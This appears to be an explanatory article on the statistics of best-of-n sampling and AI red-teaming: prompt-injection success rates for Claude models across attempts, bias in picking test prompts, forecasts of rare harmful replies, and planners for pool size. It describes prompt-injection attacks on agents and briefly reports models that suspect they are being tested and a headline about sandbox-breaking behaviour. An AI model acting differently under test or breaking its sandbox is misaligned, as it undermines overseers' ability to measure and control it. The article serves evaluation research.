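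SABER predicts the success rate as scored by a particular judge, including that judge's mistakes. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other. That gap is much larger than SABER's average error, so the choice of judge can affect the result more than extrapolation error does. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

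### What developers publish

Some developers now report success rates for more than one value of n. Many of these figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page.

Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100 in a benchmark of tool-using agents run by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat wrongly reported these figures as results for coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic uses 1, 10 and 100 attempts for the Gray Swan benchmark in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. For coding, the card gives success rates of 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

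The table compares published rates with those expected if every scenario carried the same risk on every attempt. Its figures for two newer models come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection (IPI), as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured rate | Rate if all risks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
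| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking, no added safeguards | 0.71% | 200 | 28.6% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the equal-risk figure, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The coding and computer-use attackers could refine their attacks between attempts, so those attempts weren't independent and the last column is only a reference point.

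For the tool-use figures, a beta distribution that matches the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, which is 22 points too high. The three figures better fit a simpler pattern in which 63% of scenarios each fail on about 7.5% of attempts and the rest never fail. Under that pattern, more attempts of the same kind would barely raise the rate. Three figures can't establish the pattern, but they show that extrapolating from a beta distribution can be wrong within 100 attempts.

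Some of these tests also seem small. The attack success rates for computer use at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests about 14 scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without added safeguards and 92.9% with them. With 14 scenarios, that is a difference of one scenario, which is not evidence that the safeguards helped attackers.

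Even with n fixed, attacker strength and setting affect the result. In computer use with extended thinking, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 200 attempts, while VentureBeat reports a 78.6% success rate for its successor, Opus 4.6, without safeguards. After the Opus 4.5 result, Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks, so a harder test may explain part of the increase. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a one-attempt success rate of 7.03% in coding with thinking on and no safeguards, about 14 times the 0.5% on the IPI benchmark.

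The risk figures of 63% for Opus 4.5 and 2% for Opus 5 are not directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks, with limits of 100 and 15 attempts respectively. Comparisons within the IPI benchmark are more reliable. At 15 attempts, Schneier's figures are 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the later Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation reported.

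### Choosing from a pool of test prompts

Red-teamers often have a model generate a large pool of candidate test prompts and keep those that an automated check accepts. The check might accept any prompt that drew at least one flagged reply. Treating all accepted prompts as equally good hides differences in how severe the flagged replies are and how consistently each prompt draws them.

A yes-or-no verdict scores vague general advice the same as a detailed harmful answer. Some prompts are also harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the set of 160 and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and it makes the 83% from plain repetition harder to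 interpret.

Prompts also vary in how consistently they produce harmful replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a test of Claude 2 that drew five replies to each of 328 prompts and found harmful replies to four of the prompts. For one of those four, only about half of the sampled replies were harmful. If one harmful reply in five is enough to flag a prompt, four flagged prompts could mean that anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% of all replies were harmful. That share matters more to users than the number of flagged prompts, because users receive individual replies.

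Picking the prompt with the highest observed success rate introduces another error, because that rate tends to overestimate the prompt's true rate. Suppose 100 prompts each succeed 10% of the time and a red-teamer tries each one ten times. A given prompt has a 1.3% chance of succeeding four or more times, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 100 will. On average, the top-scoring prompt succeeds in 39% of its trials, almost four times its true rate. With 1,000 prompts, that average rises to about 50%, even though each prompt's true rate is still 10%.

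The red-teamer can correct this error by retesting the leading prompt and reporting only the new results. In the example, 100 new attempts would give about ten successes, with a standard error of three. Including the original trials would bring back some of the inflation.

If prompts differ in their true success rates, a high observed rate reflects both luck and a stronger prompt. The beta model can estimate how much each contributes. Suppose the true rates follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 9, so they average 10%. A prompt with four successes in ten trials then has an expected true rate of (1 + 4)/(10 + 10), or 25%. This estimate depends on choosing the right distribution. Fresh trials of the same prompt can estimate its rate without assuming one.

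Fresh trials correct for luck in the choice of prompt, but not for a biased judge. A prompt may score highest in the pool because it produces odd replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones, and the same judge will repeat those mistakes on the new trials. The red-teamer needs a different judge, or a person, to check the replies.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst prompt in a large set from a much smaller set. Here n is the number of different prompts, not the number of attempts at each.

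The method first estimates, for every prompt in a small set, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. These estimates can reveal risk even if no sampled reply was harmful. The method then takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fits a line relating those probabilities to how rare such prompts are. Under this model, the logarithm of the highest probability among n prompts shrinks towards zero as a power of n.

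For example, suppose the worst prompt in ten has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure and the worst in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 1% and the worst in 10,000 has a probability of 10%. A developer who tested 100 prompts would probably see no failure but would have reason to expect one at a larger scale.

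Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. That is a loose standard, since a forecast of 1% would meet it if the measured value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

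Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which Jones and colleagues could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. A model can express the same information in many ways, so they also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts missed the actual probability by 0.17 on average, and 75% correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Measuring probabilities by sampling reintroduces the problem of the lucky prompt, because the ten highest observed rates are the most likely to be too high.

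A large set of prompts can be risky even if no single prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk over all prompts.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but an attacker has good reason to use different ones. The line depends on only ten prompts, so it can also change considerably between test sets. The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has measured that.

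### What a clean result proves

If a test finds no harmful replies, the harm rate may still be above zero. For n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Kaur calculates that no failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. That would be reassuring for a minor fault but not for a catastrophic one.

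The table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts a clean result needs to be strong evidence. The last two rows compare a model with the harm rate at the top of the column to one with half that rate.

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
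| The odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

Kaur concludes that public benchmarks, which have up to about 2,100 prompts in her sample, can provide useful evidence about common harms but not about very rare ones. She assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them. She also treated prompts as independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations on the same template, so the number of prompts needed is higher than her figures.

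Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results are evidence for the safer model, because a model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate would fail between two and three times. When the harm rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is evidence for the riskier model and outweighs a clean result.

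Trials are harder to count when the attacker adapts. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because the attempts depend on one another. A single campaign can still provide strong evidence if it would probably have exposed an unsafe model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would not change those odds. Developers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur says almost none report the result.

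The 0% attack success rates that developers publish also need upper bounds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable to the same attacker. The 0% for Opus 4.5 in computer use is much weaker evidence because it comes from only 14 scenarios, which puts the upper bound at 19%. Making 200 attempts at each scenario doesn't lower that bound, because extra attempts at the same scenario don't show how other scenarios would turn out.

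An upper bound estimated from tests does not cover real use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two new Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running more of the same tests would tighten the bound on their behaviour under test but would not resolve that uncertainty.

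## Tests of rules for choosing the pool size

Users of best-of-n sampling must choose n before seeing how other pool sizes would have performed. The pool size that scored highest in a finished experiment may have done so partly by luck, so it is fairer to set the rule on some tasks and test it on others.

### From a small pilot to a plan

Iyengar tested a planner in this way. For a given budget per task, the planner chooses how many candidates to draw, which models to draw them from and how strictly to check them.

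The user first runs a pilot, usually drawing 32 candidates for each task in a group, running the filter on them and labelling each one correct or wrong. The planner uses these counts to estimate how solve rates and the filter's errors vary between tasks. It fits a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task, as Kazdan and colleagues do.

The planner then compares several options. Each option specifies one model or a mix of two, along with a number of judge calls or a cut-off score. The budget determines the pool size. For example, if a draw uses 1 unit and a check uses 0.25, a budget of 4 units allows three checked candidates. The planner uses the success formula to predict selected accuracy for each option and picks the option with the highest predicted value.

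The planner also estimates how often two models fail on the same tasks. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. If the models failed independently, mixing them would add about 5 points. The planner predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the measured gain was 1.6.

For each test, Iyengar ran the pilot on a random half of the tasks and scored the planner's choice on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best option on that other half, averaged over budgets and repeated splits.

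| Test | Planner | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated filter | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, simulated filter | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5.31 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, cut-off on a judge's score | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

The planner stayed within about 0.8 points of the best option, while each of the eight fixed rules fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test. These rules included always using the strongest model, always calling the judge once and always using a cut-off of 0.5. In four of the six tests, the best fixed rule was one that Iyengar adapted from work by Singhi and colleagues. As the budget grows, it increases the number of candidates faster than the number of checks.

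The planner's figures slightly overstate its performance because they come from the version best suited to each test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a version that ignored the link between an issue's difficulty and the filter's leniency fell 2.36 points short, hardly better than the fixed cut-off. A version that chose automatically whether to account for that link fell 0.56 points short.

The gap on MATH is also partly an artefact. One draw from Llama-3-70B costs about eight units, so the strongest-model rule submits nothing when the budget is 4, while the planner draws three candidates from the 8B model and succeeds on 36% of tasks. In practice, few people would follow the strongest-model rule at that budget. With real tests on CodeContests, the planner beat the rule by only 0.32 points, which could be due to chance. When Iyengar gave all models the same price per token, the rule beat the planner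 by half a point.

The planner can choose well even when its predictions are poor. On MATH, its largest error at each budget averaged 11 points, but its choices fell only 0.54 points short. If the second half of the tasks happens to be harder, the planner overestimates every option by a similar amount, and their order barely changes. With error defined as predicted minus true accuracy, Iyengar proves that

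shortfall ≤ error for the chosen option − error for the best option

This holds because the planner predicted that the option it chose would be at least as accurate as the best one. Iyengar also derives a guarantee that allows for an unlucky split of the tasks, but with 70 CodeContests problems in each half, it only limits the shortfall to about 60 points, so the evidence for the planner comes from its measured results.

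### Why the filter should get stricter as the pool grows

For a given solve rate, selected accuracy depends only on the true accept rate t when n is 1, and only on the ratio of t to the false accept rate f when n is very large. A strict filter usually has a lower t but a higher t/f, so it does badly in small pools and well in large ones.

The table uses invented rates for a task with a solve rate of 0.3. The lenient filter accepts 90% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones, and the strict filter accepts 70% and 10%.

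| Pool size n | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| 4 | 30% | 47% | 55% |
| 8 | 30% | 49% | 70% |

Iyengar's planner followed the same pattern on SWE-Bench Verified. It used no filter with one attempt per issue, where filtering lowers the success rate. It used a lenient cut-off with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more.

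The "best option" in this test is only the best on the planner's list, which contained three cut-offs and no filter. The list left out submitting the highest-scoring patch, which beat the best of the three cut-offs by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. The planner can therefore perform almost as well as the best option on its list and still do worse than a method that isn't on it.

### Stopping early and reusing the savings

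If the program will submit a random candidate from those that pass the filter, it can stop drawing as soon as one passes without losing accuracy. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, using the solve rates and filter errors measured on each task. The budgets are in units of one draw from an 8B model.

| Budget per task | Success, fixed plan | Success, stopping at first acceptance | Budget spent when stopping | Success, savings moved to other tasks |
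|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 93% | 7.8% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 10.9% | 85% | 11.6% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 15.2% | 75% | 16.0% |

Stopping early gave almost the same success rate for 5–25% less spending. In the last column, the program spent the savings on tasks that had no accepted candidate yet. After each rejection, it updated its estimates and made the next draw with the task and model that had the best chance of a correct acceptance per unit of cost. This raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average, to about that of the best fixed plan in hindsight.

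Most of that gain came from moving the savings, which alone added about 0.37 points with the original mix of models. The remaining 0.19 points could be due to chance.

The gains are small partly because none of the models ever solves most of these problems. Wrong programs rarely pass the public tests, so extra draws on hard tasks are fairly safe. With a filter that accepted more wrong programs, more of those draws would end in a wrong submission, and the method doesn't account for that risk.

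### Predicting results beyond the pilot

A user may also want to predict the results of a much larger pool. Iyengar compared the planner's predictions with those from a power law fitted to the pilot results. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over all pool sizes between the pilot and the largest pool.

| Prediction | Largest pool | Planner | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected accuracy, MATH and CodeContests, simulated filter | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
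| Selected accuracy, CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Selected accuracy, HumanEval, original tests | About 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Selected accuracy, SWE-Bench Verified, cut-offs | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Selected accuracy, SWE-Bench Verified, top score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The power law does badly with the simulated filter because it keeps predicting growth after selected accuracy has reached its ceiling. That test favours the planner, since the simulated filter makes the kind of errors the planner assumes. With real unit tests, the planner's advantage shrinks to about half a point.

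The planner loses on coverage, which has no such ceiling and often follows a power law. It also loses on top-score selection, where its predictions depend on the extreme upper tail of the scores, because a pilot of six attempts per issue contains few scores from that tail.

A pilot is useful only if it resembles the candidates the user will draw later. In another test, Iyengar treated each of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as one attempt. When a small pilot contained only the oldest systems, every method badly underestimated coverage because the later systems were much stronger. Someone who switches to a new model therefore needs a new pilot, which must measure the filter's errors as well as the solve rates.

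A pilot also requires a label for every candidate, so 64 MATH problems with 32 candidates each require 2,048 labels per model. A script can produce these labels when the answers are known. For real software issues, a person or a test suite more thorough than the filter has to judge each patch, and a developer who had such a suite could use it as the filter.

Iyengar is the sole author of this October 2026 preprint and took all the data from public releases. Both halves of each test came from the same benchmark, so the results show that the planner works on similar tasks. They provide little evidence of how well it would work if a company ran the pilot on public problems and then used the planner on its own code.

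### A stopping rule that needs no labels

Yano and colleagues avoid labels by using only the scores of the candidates drawn so far. Their rule applies to top-score selection, where a larger pool can lower accuracy. After at least 32 draws on a problem, a program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct candidates and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower distribution has the wider spread, the program calculates the crossover n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates. It then submits the one with the highest score.

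Yano and colleagues tested the rule on the large pools that Brown and colleagues released. For four reward models, it saved 5–9% of the draws when the planned pool size was 64 and 21–32% when it was 8,192. Accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. They also list savings of 2–4% at a planned size of 32, although the rule as they describe it can't stop before the 32nd draw.

Using a smaller pool would have achieved some of this. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the rule saved 28% of 8,192 draws and lost 0.1 points. Interpolating between the published pool sizes suggests that drawing 28% fewer candidates on every problem would have lost about 0.2 points.

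The rule helps more on problems where accuracy falls as the pool grows, but it tends to stop too late. With the reward model that gained most, accuracy on those problems fell from 19.0% at 32 candidates to 5.7% at 8,192. The stopping rule kept accuracy at 11.6%, preventing less than half of the decline. This fits the earlier calculation in which accuracy peaked well before n*.

The rule can also mistake wrong candidates for correct ones. The wrong candidates had the higher mean score in 11% of cases. In most of these, they also had the wider spread, so the rule would not stop early and would do no harm. In 1.4% of all cases, the correct candidates had the lower mean and the wider spread. A large pool would eventually favour them, but the rule could stop before that happened. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two means reduces the 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share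 of cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

Those percentages come from labelled scores, so they don't measure how well the mixture separates correct candidates from wrong ones. A program can fit two distributions even when every candidate is wrong. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that scores without two clear groups need further study.

They also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues. With an average of up to 64 draws per problem, the methods performed about equally well. At 1,024 draws, the new rule reached 33.9%, and the best version of the earlier rule reached 32.2%.

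### Predicting which models will gain

A team with many models may first want to know which ones are worth using with best-of-n. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) tried to predict this before a reward model scores any answers. They studied 56 combinations of base model, training method and subject, 40 in mathematics and 16 in programming. For each, they drew 64 answers to each of 200 prompts at three temperatures. They defined the gain from best-of-n as best-of-64 accuracy minus single-answer accuracy.

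Their predictor is a linear regression on four statistics:

- how much the share of the most common answer varies between prompts
- the median entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread
- how much the answers vary in length
- how early the first correct answer appears, the only statistic that needs labels

Zhang and Li held out each group of combinations that shared a base model and subject, fitted the regression to the rest and predicted the gains of the held-out group. The predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.90.

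The predictor may not need all four statistics. On 50 of the combinations, average answer entropy alone reached 0.889, compared with 0.890 for the full predictor. Entropy works because if a model always gives the same answer, the selector has nothing to choose between and the gain is zero.

The predictor saves time mainly by reducing reward-model scoring, which took about 30 minutes of GPU time per combination. Fitting it required scoring about 19 combinations, so it saves time overall only after a team has skipped scoring about 19 others. In a test of an earlier 18-statistic version, the five combinations with the highest predicted gains improved by 18 points on average, compared with 9 for five random ones.

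The earlier version failed two tests. Its correlation with gains from majority voting was 0.00, and when Zhang and Li held out all the programming tasks, the correlation was −0.56. For programs, their agreement measure compared only function names and arguments, which can match even when two programs behave differently. The method ranks models at a given pool size and doesn't choose n for any of them.

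### When several answers may be submitted

Some tasks allow up to k submissions and count only the best one. For these tasks, *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that combines voting with a reward model. The rule discards answers that appear rarely in the pool, then submits the k remaining answers with the highest reward scores.

The reason for discarding rare answers is that a reward model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about them. Suppose quality and scores both run from 0 to 1, and the squared error of the scores, averaged over the answers the model generates, is at most ε². An answer with probability q contributes q times its own squared error to that average, so

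largest possible error for that answer = ε/√q

With ε = 0.05, the score of an answer that appears once in 25 draws can be off by at most 0.25. For an answer that appears once in 400 draws, the error can be as large as 1, enough to put a worthless answer at the top. A larger pool contains more of these rare answers, so the worst-case loss from best-of-n grows with n. Voting, however, usually leaves out the correct answer after enough draws if at least k wrong answers are more common.

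Di and colleagues prove that their rule's worst-case loss doesn't grow with n. Let C be 1 divided by the probability that a single draw gives the best answer. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the loss is at most a constant times

error in the best answer's score + ε√(C/k)

No rule can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than this as k grows. The rule also beat voting and best-of-n in reported experiments on mathematics problems.

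Like voting, the rule works only when a program can compare answers. Its frequency cut-off can also discard a correct answer that the model rarely gives, so a high cut-off would have been risky on the olympiad programming problems that Samadi and colleagues studied, where correct programs were rare.
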